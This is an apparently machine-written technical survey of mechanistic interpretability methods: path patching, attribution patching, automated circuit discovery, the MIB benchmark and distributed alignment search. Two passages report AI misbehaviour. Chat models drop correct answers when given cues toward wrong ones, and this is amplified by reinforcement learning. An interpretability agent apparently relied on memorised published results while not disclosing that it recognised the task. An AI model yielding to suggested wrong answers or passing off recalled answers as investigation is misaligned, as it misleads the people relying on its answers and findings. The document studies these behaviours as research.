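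The same passage shows why they measured the size of each change instead of comparing average losses. It mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the full model predicted "Folk" by induction. The patched model was worse at induction, so it gave "Jazz" a higher probability and had a lower loss. Averaging the losses would have let this improvement offset a failure elsewhere.

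The final version still leaves 26.5% unexplained. The score measures only whether the chosen paths are sufficient, so even a perfect score would not show that an account is complete. If five identical components decide an output by majority vote, any three of them score 100%, although the network uses all five.

### Tracing wrong answers to a shared set of heads

Path tests also need controls. Chat models often abandon a right answer when the prompt contains a cue towards a wrong one. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied four kinds of cue in multiple-choice questions: a remark such as "I think the answer is B", a made-up earlier turn in which the model appears to choose the wrong option, an irrelevant detail about that option, and an example that repeats the question with a wrong answer.

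These cues seem to work largely through the same heads, although researchers usually treat them as separate biases. For prompts where a cue had changed the model's answer, Gupta and colleagues replaced some heads' outputs at the last token with the same heads' outputs on the prompt without the cue. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching eight heads restored 69 to 92% of the right answers, while patching random sets of eight restored at most 8%. In two of these models, patching heads chosen without using one of the cue types still restored 60 to 98% of the answers that cue had changed. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

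Some heads, which Gupta and colleagues call readers, attend mostly to the letter of the suggested option. Others, which they call writers, attend mostly elsewhere, but patching them restores many answers. This suggests a path in which readers pick up the letter and writers pass it on.

They tested the path in Gemma-2-2b, on 76 answers that a cue had changed:

| Heads patched | Answers restored | Answers restored with the writers frozen |
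|---|---|---|
| Three readers | 17 | 1 |
| Three random heads from the same layers | 10 | 3 |

The first row alone is weak evidence for the path, because freezing the writers also removed most of the random heads' effect. The writers pass on the effects of other heads in these layers, so the path through them is not specific to the readers. The label "reader" is also weak evidence of a head's role. The suggested letter also appears among the answer options, and a head may attend to it simply because the model is about to choose it. In the three larger models where eight heads were enough, most readers had almost no effect when patched alone.

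*The Key Handoff* (2026) also compares selected heads with random sets of the same size in models that combine attention with other kinds of layers. Its path patching passes on only the changes in the selected heads of one layer. In Nemotron-H, eight heads transmitted most of the effect of looking up a stored value.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether training a model to be an assistant creates the attention heads that cause cue-following. Copying the pretrained model's query and output weights for these heads into the assistant version barely changed how often it followed cues, so the difference in cue-following between the two versions does not come from those weights. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained cues, was enough to make it follow cues in chat format.

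A final stage of reinforcement learning then strengthened the cues' effect in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out how, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the model versions from before and after this stage. In both training pipelines they tested, the swap moved each version 61 to 73% of the way to the other's sensitivity to suggested answers. In OLMo-2-7B, swapping only the queries moved each version 54 to 57% of the way.

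The findings apply mainly to multiple choice. On free-form answers, patching the same heads restored only 16% of changed answers in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Weakening the cue is not a good remedy, because reducing attention to it by 90% in Gemma-2-2b removed 75% of the errors that wrong cues added but also 76% of the accuracy that correct cues added.

### Complete paths, and how many there are

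Patching a single link still mixes the effects of several paths, because a change at the receiver can reach the output by every later route. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti et al., 2025) introduces Isolating Path Effects, a method that measures the effect of one complete path from the input to the logits. The method computes how the first component's output changes, passes only that change to the next component, and repeats this to the end of the path.

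The small network above contains the path x → f0 → f1 → output. Removing x from f0's input changes f0's output by −2. Passing this change only to f1 lowers f1's input from 3 to 1 and its output from 9 to 1, a change of −8. Adding −8 to the network's original output gives 4, as before. If we instead changed the link from x to f0 and recomputed everything after it, the network's output would fall to 2, because f0 also feeds directly into the output.

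The number of complete paths grows exponentially with depth. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and 26¹² (about 10¹⁷) paths through the model's 12 layers, even without counting token positions or separating queries, keys and values.

Brunello and colleagues therefore search backwards from the logits and extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a complete path matters no more than the partial path it extends. The assumption can fail when two paths have large effects that cancel, since the partial path they share may then seem unimportant.

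On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of the connections. On a public benchmark where higher scores are better, the version that uses a second prompt scored 2.24 for this task, close to the best listed method's 2.30. With Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.35, little better than a random circuit's 0.28. Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few connections in the deeper model.

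Searching link by link takes less computation. Once the first two runs are saved, each sender needs two more, so testing every head in GPT-2 small against one group of receivers takes at most 290 runs per pair of prompts. Testing all 9,504 pairs of heads separately for queries, keys and values would take about 57,000 runs. Qwen2.5-7B has about five times as many heads but 31 times as many pairs, and each run takes longer.

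In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed by discarding heads before the search. They combined two scores that are quick to compute, one of which measures how much a head's activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts. This removed 56% of heads on average and shortened path patching by 60 to 93%.

The faster search also missed heads. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, it found 86% of the heads that the full search found, and its circuit preserved 82% of the logit difference, compared with 97% for the full search. In GPT-2 large, it found only 48% of the heads, and its circuit preserved 68% of the logit difference, compared with 93%. The full search also had a drawback in GPT-2 large, where it selected 193 heads, compared with 21 in GPT-2 small.

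## Screening thousands of components at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which takes too much compute in larger models. For one pair of 100-token prompts, patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at every position takes 120,000 runs, and doing the same for its 307,200 MLP neurons takes about 31 million.

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda (2023) proposed estimating all these effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so for the heads of GPT-2 XL the estimate takes about 30,000 times less computation than patching each head at each position separately. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then test individual positions only for the important heads.

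### Replacing the patch with a gradient

The backward pass is the calculation that developers use to train a network. It gives a gradient, which lists how much a chosen measure would change for a small change in each number. Training uses the gradients of the weights. Attribution patching leaves the weights alone and uses the gradients of the activations:

estimated effect = gradient · (replacement activation − original activation)

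Suppose a head's output is (1, 4) in the corrupted run and (3, 3) in the clean one, and the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that output in the corrupted run is (0.5, 0.2). Copying in the clean output changes the head's output by (2, −1), so the estimated effect on the logit difference is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The same backward pass gives the gradient for every other activation, so each further estimate takes only a few multiplications.

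The estimates also add up within a layer, so an MLP's estimate is the sum of its neurons' estimates. Estimates from different layers do not add up this way, because a later head's output depends on the outputs of earlier heads.

Attribution patching assumes that the model's output changes linearly with an activation near its original value. Nanda found that this approximation works decently for small components such as head outputs but badly for the residual stream, where a patch changes much more at once. He recommends the method for generating hypotheses. For that purpose, missing an important component is worse than a false positive, because exact patching can later rule one out, but nobody will patch a component that the screen discarded.

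### How the estimate goes wrong

A simple function shows how inaccurate a straight-line estimate can be. Suppose the measure is 10 tanh(a), which rises steeply around a = 0 and levels off on both sides, and the patch changes the activation a from 3 to 0. At 3 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.099, so the estimated change is 0.099 × (−3), or −0.30, while the true change is −9.95.

One could add a second-order term, which accounts for how the slope itself changes at the starting point. It contributes −0.88, for a total of −1.18. The curve is still nearly flat at 3, and neither its slope nor its curvature there gives much hint of the steep part. Looking at several points along the way works far better:

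| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Slope at the starting point | −0.30 |
| Slope and curvature at the starting point | −1.18 |
| Slope and curvature, in five steps | −9.77 |
| Average slope at a = 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 | −9.94 |
| Exact patching | −9.95 |

Attention has a similar flat region. When a head puts 99.9% of its attention on one token, a small change to its query barely changes the attention pattern, although a large change could shift its attention to another token.

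Cancellation causes a different kind of error. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1.0 along one route and lowers it by 0.9 along another. Its net effect is 0.1, but if the estimate for the first route is 10% too low, the estimated net effect is zero.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues addressed both problems in 2024 with AtP*. It changes how the estimate handles the softmax, the function that turns query-key matches into attention weights, and blocks some of the gradient's paths to limit cancellation. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AtP* on Pythia-410M and found that it reduced the typical error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%.

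Integrated gradients, an older technique, averages the gradient at several points between the original and replacement activations (fourth row of the table). Applied to one head at a time, it approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows. But it takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt with ten points and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, which Zhang and Wang estimate at about 25 days of GPU time per task. Exact patching needs only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, so this version saves no time. The practical version moves all components together from one run's values towards the other's, which takes only a few passes in total, but each component's score then also depends on the changes to the others.

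### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang's own remedy adds the second-order term. With δ for the change in the activation and H for the table of second derivatives (the Hessian), it reads

corrected estimate = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The table H would be enormous, but a second backward pass computes the product Hδ without building it. When the change is large, the method can divide it into several steps and recalculate the gradient and curvature at each one.

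For MLP neurons, the error in these estimates comes mainly from curvature in the rest of the network rather than in the neuron's own nonlinear function. Zhang and Wang compared the neuron's local curvature with the curvature of the whole path from the neuron to the output. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66, with a correlation of 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than leaving them uncorrected.

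They measured accuracy on the five heads with the largest exact effects in each task, dividing the average error by the range of exact effects across heads:

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
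| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error. The patch changed the activations so much that the curvature at the starting point did not predict the curvature along the rest of the path, and the correction overshot. Taking five steps fixed this, but the error was only slightly lower than without any correction. Every method did poorly on factual recall. Integrated gradients with ten points still had an error of 41% on Gemma-2-2B.

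The correction is fast only if one calculation covers all heads, which takes about 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching. But that calculation also includes interactions between heads, which are not part of the effect of patching a single head. Correcting each head separately avoids these interactions but takes two backward passes per head, which is more computation than the one forward pass needed to patch the head exactly.

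### Flagging unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their reliability score divides its size by the size of the original estimate:

score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |gradient · δ|

A score near 0 suggests that the straight line is a good approximation, and a score near 1 suggests that the error may be as large as the estimate. Despite the score's name, a high value means low reliability. In the tanh example, the score is 0.88 / 0.30, or about 3. This would correctly mark the estimate as unreliable, although the true error is more than 30 times the estimate.

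In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off.

Zhang and Wang suggest applying the second-order correction only to flagged components. This saves less than it seems to, because calculating the score already produces the one-step correction. The score is more useful for deciding which components should get additional steps or exact patches.

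Screening can miss important heads, such as head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) of GPT-2 small. On the IOI task, exact patching gave L4H11 an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have discarded it. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold. Zhang and Wang call L4H11 a duplicate token head, but Wang and colleagues label it a previous token head in their circuit.

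This was an unusual error in an otherwise good ranking. The 20 heads with the highest estimates included 19 of the true top 20, and correcting the estimates brought this to all 20.

### Learning from a few exact patches

Exact patches can also improve the estimates for components that nobody patched. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the errors of many components have the same sign on a given prompt. If exact patching of a small sample shows that the estimates are typically 0.02 too high, one can subtract 0.02 from the estimates for the other components.

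One method patches a sample of components spread evenly over large and small estimates, shifts the remaining estimates by the sample's median error, and uses the remaining computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, the method's average error with 256 exact patches per layer was 17 to 26% lower than when the same computing time was used only to patch the components with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because shifting by the median error of the components with the largest estimates usually made the results less accurate.

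The benefit is for people who need accurate values for all components. Patching the neurons with the largest estimates was already nearly perfect for finding the ten most important ones.

The errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so one can learn a correction for each component from a few prompts and apply it to the average effect over many others. This reduced the error by 75 to 79% on factual recall but increased it by 52% on the IOI task in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues think the components they chose to measure gave a biased picture of the errors.

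### Searching for a whole circuit

A list of important heads omits the connections between them. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, or edges, among its heads, MLPs, input and output if queries, keys and values are counted separately. Researchers have automated the search for the edges a given behaviour depends on.

Conmy and colleagues introduced Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) in 2023. It prunes the graph with exact patches:

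1. Start with all edges and work backwards from the output.
2. Replace what one edge carries with its value from the corrupted run.
3. If the output changes by less than a threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Move on to the next edge, and stop when none are left to test.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The result can depend on the order of testing, because if either of two edges can do the same job, the loop removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. The search is also slow. In a comparison in *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026), ACDC needed 11,918 runs of the model to reduce the IOI graph to 211 edges.

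Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the exact patches with estimates. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

score = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · gradient at v's input

Researchers then keep the edges with the largest scores. Zhang and Wang scored all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds. A variant called EAP-IG took 4.9 seconds. It uses integrated gradients, usually with five points. EAP scores each edge on its own, so it can miss edges that matter only in combination.

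Learned masks screen many edges together by giving each edge a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of its clean signal passes through. Training adjusts the numbers to shut off as many edges as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original. The edges with high numbers after training form the circuit. This method requires a new round of training for each task and a lot of memory for large models.

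All these methods usually treat an edge as equally relevant at every token position. If an edge scores +100 at one position and −100 at another, its total is zero and the search discards it. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of cancellation on the IOI task by ranking the edges with and without letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of sentences changed.

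A position-aware version of EAP scores each position separately and adds edges that run between positions through attention. On a task where GPT-2 small completes a range of years, its circuits matched the model about as well as position-blind circuits that had far more edges. To handle sentences of different lengths, a language model labels spans by their role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject.

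### Comparing the methods on MIB

Until 2025, researchers chose their own tasks and measures to test each new search method. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

A method submits circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The benchmark replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt and calculates

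faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is a logit difference. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. MIB summarises the values for all sizes in two ways. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. A circuit that scored 1.3 at every size would have a CPR of 1.3, which looks excellent, and a CMD of 0.3, which doesn't. It overshoots the model, perhaps because it leaves out components that lower the right answer's score.

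These are some of the CMD scores from the original study:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

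EAP-IG with interpolated inputs did best overall. Exact patching, which measures the effects that the other methods estimate, did very well on GPT-2 small but poorly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that the benchmark tests the effect of removing many edges, which the effect of removing one edge may not predict. More accurate scores for single edges therefore don't guarantee a better circuit.

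The choice of replacement values also mattered. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, EAP's score worsened from 0.03 to 0.28 when it used average activations instead of activations from a matched prompt. Matched prompts had an advantage because the benchmark's own test uses them.

Newer methods have improved on these baselines. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, which passes importance back through the network using modified rules instead of ordinary gradients. RelP had the best CMD on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. Zhang and Wang's five-step correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of six settings, none of which involved Llama.

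*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) presented JuntaLearner, which scores heads in groups. At each step it draws sets of heads, patches each set as a whole, and makes heads from high-scoring sets more likely to appear in the next draw. The sets start large, to reveal effects that need several heads, and then shrink to separate the important heads from the rest. The method can also hold some later components at their original values so that they can't compensate for the patch.

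On the IOI task, when the researchers patched each group of heads alone, self-repair made the backup heads look more important than the name movers, with an effect of 0.74 compared with 0.14. When they held later components fixed in some of the tests, the name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60.

On MIB's public test set, JuntaLearner had better CMD scores than the circuits released with *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), another recent method that learns its scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues criticise both of MIB's summary measures for giving a step from 1% to 2% of the components no more weight than a step from 50% to 51%. Nearly any ranking recovers the behaviour when the circuit keeps half the model, so small circuits are more informative.

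### Programs that learn to search

Most of these methods start from scratch for each behaviour. Khadka instead used reinforcement learning to train a single program to prune circuits in GPT-2 small, using twelve behaviours from three families. EAP-IG first narrows the graph to 3,000 edges. At each step, the program then removes up to 30 edges, removes all the remaining edges out of one component, or ends the pruning. The reward favours small circuits and penalises those that reproduce the model's output too poorly.

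Khadka compared it with ACDC and EAP-IG, aiming for a faithfulness of at least 0.9, measured here by comparing whole probability distributions. The table gives the number of edges kept, with the number of model runs in brackets. EAP-IG needs almost no further runs once it has scored the edges.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
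| Greater-than | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 (2,422) |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 (9,782) | 2,000 | 700 (2,494) |

The program had not seen the last two behaviours in its main training. It learned something general about pruning, since programs trained from scratch on such behaviours kept 1.3 to 3.3 times as many edges. But its circuits were larger than ACDC's on nine of ten behaviours, and it doesn't yet save computation. The main training took about 600,000 runs, and adapting it to each new behaviour took another 40,000, which is more than ACDC needs for the whole search.

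*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) takes a similar approach with a graph neural network, which operates on nodes and edges. The network learns from models with known circuits and then predicts circuits for new models and tasks. The results are preliminary.

### Language models as researchers

Once a search has produced a circuit, someone has to work out what its parts do. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave this job to Claude Opus 4.1. They supplied a list of heads and MLPs from a published circuit, which the model investigated one by one. It could inspect attention patterns, decode intermediate layers, patch activations and write new prompts to test its hypotheses. Across six circuits, GPT-5 judged that the model's explanations often matched the published ones.

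The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because when the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit, it listed the groups of heads with their layer and head numbers without running any experiments. During the investigation, it had not mentioned recognising the task and had mostly avoided the published terms. Its answers there also contained mistakes, so they did not reveal that it already knew the paper.

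The researchers tested whether Claude relied on the experiments by mixing its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once the shuffled share exceeded 70%, so memory alone cannot explain the performance. Below that level accuracy declined little, perhaps because Claude could still make sense of the noisy results or because it filled the gaps from memory.

When Claude disagrees with a published explanation, the explanation itself may be wrong. An earlier study had labelled a head in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Comparing only the final answers also gives no credit for a better investigation. Claude scored about as well when it received a fixed set of results and answered in one go as when it designed its own experiments.

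*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instead bases its benchmark on small models trained to contain known circuits. There is therefore a definite right answer, and prior knowledge of GPT-2 should help an agent much less.

### Screen, flag, confirm

For the heads of a model like GPT-2 small, exact patching alone may be enough. For larger models or finer components, a sensible order is:

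1. **Choose the measure.** Check that it tracks the behaviour before attributing anything to components, as *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) does.
2. **Screen.** Run attribution patching on all components, or EAP-IG on all edges. Keep token positions separate where possible, and rank by the size of the effect so that helpful and harmful components both show up.
3. **Flag.** Mark components with a high reliability score, especially those just below the cut-off.
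4. **Confirm.** Patch the top-ranked and flagged components exactly, along with a random sample of the rest. If several of the random ones turn out to matter, the screen has missed too much.

Patching each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B exactly on 100 pairs of prompts takes 102,400 runs. Screening with reliability scores takes the equivalent of about 1,200 runs, and confirming 40 top-ranked, 10 flagged and 10 random heads takes another 6,000, for a total of about a fourteenth of the full search. The heads that pass still need patching as a group to check for interactions and self-repair.

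## Testing what information a component carries

Patching can show that a head affects the model's output without showing what information the head carries. If changing a head's output makes the model answer "John" instead of "Mary", the head might carry a name, the position of a name, or the finished answer. To tell these apart, researchers need a hypothesis about what the head carries and an experiment whose result depends on whether that hypothesis is true.

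### What a probe can miss

A linear probe is the usual first step. For an activation h, a yes-or-no probe computes w · h + b and predicts yes if the result is positive. Researchers fit the vector w and the number b to labelled examples.

Suppose a component outputs (2, 0) when "Mary" comes first in the sentence and (−2, 0) when "John" does. A probe on the first number always identifies which name came first. But if later layers read only the second number, the model cannot use that information. Copying the component's whole output from one kind of sentence into the other would reveal this, because the model's answer would stay the same.

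Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) describe a similar real case in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Konrad and colleagues had found that a linear probe could detect moral framing in a model's activations. The direction that carried the framing was nearly at right angles to the one that determined the model's judgments, and it had no measurable effect on those judgments.

A powerful probe can also compute something the model doesn't. If a model stores a and b separately, a large enough probe can learn to add them, even if the model never does. One safeguard is a control task, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels. A probe that also succeeds at this has probably memorised its training data. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that researchers never settled how complex a probe should be.

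### Swapping an intermediate result

An interchange intervention, the swap described earlier for a network that adds three numbers, can also separate rival hypotheses about what a component holds. Suppose the network computes (a + b) + c. One run, the donor, has the input 3 + 4 + 5, so a + b is 7. The other, the recipient, has the input 1 + 3 + 2. If the component holds a + b, copying it from the donor into the recipient should give 7 + 2 = 9. Other hypotheses predict other outputs:

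| What the component holds | Output after the copy |
|---|---|
| a + b | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| a only | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 |
| b only | 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 |
| The final answer | 12 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

The inputs have to be chosen so that these predictions differ. If the donor were 3 + 4 + 2, a component that held only the final answer would also give 9.

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) applies this kind of test to a model that processes images and text. In one example, the recipient's intermediate value is 2 and the next step adds 3. The donor's intermediate value is 12 and its final answer is 11. The model should answer 15 if the copy transfers the intermediate value, or 11 if it transfers the final answer. The changes in the model's answers did not support the predicted transfer of the intermediate value. As a control, copying activations from a run into itself left the answer unchanged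 in all 128 trials, so the copying procedure was not disrupting the model.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of donor and recipient pairs for which the network's output matches the prediction. The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues uses it to look for the carried 1 in addition. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47, so copying only the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. A swap that has no effect still counts as a match when the predicted answer is the original one. This is the case for about a quarter of pairs with MIB's mix of carry examples, so a score of 30% is weak evidence.

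High accuracy supports the claim that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. An algorithm is a causal abstraction if the network's internal states can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. The definition requires agreement on all the interventions it allows, but experiments test only a sample of them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the translation need not be unique. Several different algorithms can also fit the same network.

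### Learning which direction to swap

Swapping particular neurons assumes that those neurons hold the variable, but *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes that networks often spread information over overlapping directions. Suppose two neurons store a + b along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and some other value along (0.8, −0.6). In the recipient, a + b is 4 and the other value is 5. In the donor, a + b is 7 and the other value is 0.

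| What the swap replaces | Neurons after the swap | a + b | Other value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (6.4, 0.2) | 4 | 5 |
| First neuron | (4.2, 0.2) | 2.68 | 3.24 |
| Second neuron | (6.4, 5.6) | 8.32 | 1.76 |
| Both neurons | (4.2, 5.6) | 7 | 0 |
| The a + b direction | (8.2, 2.6) | 7 | 5 |

Only the last swap changes a + b to 7 and leaves the other value alone. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns such directions from data:

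1. Write down an algorithm for the task and pick one of its variables. Choose a location in the network and the number of dimensions to swap, k.
2. Start with a random rotation of the activations at that location.
3. Run the network on a donor and a recipient. Rotate both activations, copy the first k coordinates from the donor into the recipient, rotate the result back, and let the later layers continue.
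4. Make the same swap in the algorithm to get the target output.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the network gives the target output a higher probability. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat over many pairs, then measure interchange accuracy on new ones.

When k is 1, the swap acts along a single unit vector v, and the new activation is

h(recipient) + (v · h(donor) − v · h(recipient)) v

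The new pairs in step 6 matter because the rotation has many adjustable numbers and could overfit the training pairs. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* uses a variant, Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions to swap. The search for the carry used 1,024 training pairs for each of two versions of a model. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. The carry might be somewhere else or in a form that a rotation cannot isolate, or the models might not compute it as a separate value.

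### How DAS compares with neurons and sparse autoencoders

MIB's causal-variable track compares several ways of dividing an activation into parts that researchers can swap. One is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of many features, few of which are active at once. Mueller and colleagues took SAEs that others had released, which were trained without reference to the task's algorithm, and trained a mask to choose which features to swap. They also trained a mask to choose among plain neurons. DAS instead constructs its own directions.

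For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the recipient's options are labeled A to D and the donor's are labeled W to Z, and the donor's right answer is second. Swapping in the donor's position should make the model answer "B", while swapping in the donor's letter should make it answer "X".

The table gives interchange accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

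| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, Gemma-2 | 79 (96) | 56 (76) | 48 (57) | 43 (69) |
| Answer letter, Gemma-2 | 95 (100) | 89 (100) | 76 (89) | 62 (100) |
| A city's continent, Gemma-2 | 75 (84) | 63 (65) | 64 (70) | 48 (64) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 52 (66) | 52 (64) | 41 (60) | 35 (46) |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31 (37) | 33 (45) | 32 (46) | 30 (36) |

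DAS did best on most variables, though not on the carry. Mueller and colleagues consider the carry results no better than chance for Gemma-2 and only a faint sign of success for Llama-3.1. The difference may arise because Llama-3.1 uses one token for a two-digit number, while Gemma-2 uses one for each digit.

Averaged over layers, neurons scored higher than SAE features in 14 of the 16 comparisons and tied in one. SAEs therefore did poorly at isolating variables that someone had already specified. The result is weaker evidence about their use in suggesting variables that nobody had thought of, which DAS cannot do because it needs a hypothesis first.

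### A patch that wakes a dormant pathway

DAS searches for any direction that produces the target output, so it may find one the model doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a swap can produce that output by activating a pathway that is normally inactive.

The component from the probing example outputs (2, 0) for one kind of sentence and (−2, 0) for the other. Later layers use only the second (vertical) coordinate, which is always 0. The horizontal direction is therefore disconnected, since it carries the information but affects nothing. The vertical direction is dormant, since it could affect the output but never varies.

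Now patch from (2, 0) into (−2, 0) along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The donor's projection on v is √2 and the recipient's is −√2, so the patch adds 2√2 times v, which is (2, 2):

(−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2)

The vertical coordinate is now 2, and the output changes. Patching along the diagonal turns part of the horizontal difference into vertical movement. Patching either axis alone would leave the output unchanged, as would patching the whole activation, which gives (2, 0).

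Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The S-inhibition heads pass information to the name movers about which name position to avoid. An MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, and earlier work had found that it contributed little. Its hidden layer has 3,072 neurons but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the output.

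They used DAS to find one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, and patched between sentences with the two names in opposite order. They also removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched along the rest. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the name movers' queries ignore it. A reduction above 100% means that the model now favours the wrong name on average:

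| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half the logit difference. The test sentences used new names and templates, so the direction was not just overfitted to its training examples. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect.

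The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without the disconnected part. It was also similar (cosine similarity 0.78) to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. The S-inhibition heads write to the residual stream direction. This evidence from the surrounding circuit is a better reason to trust the direction than the patch alone.

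The same problem may explain why fact editing works in layers where tracing does not locate the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that patches along one direction can often approximate ROME's edits to an MLP. Removing the disconnected part of these patches eliminated almost all of their effect. An edit can therefore succeed by creating a pathway for the new fact, whether or not the layer stored the old one.

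### The dispute over the illusion

Several of the researchers who developed DAS objected to calling this an illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), they argue that the patches reveal how the network's representations work, and that the test for disconnected parts can reject a good explanation.

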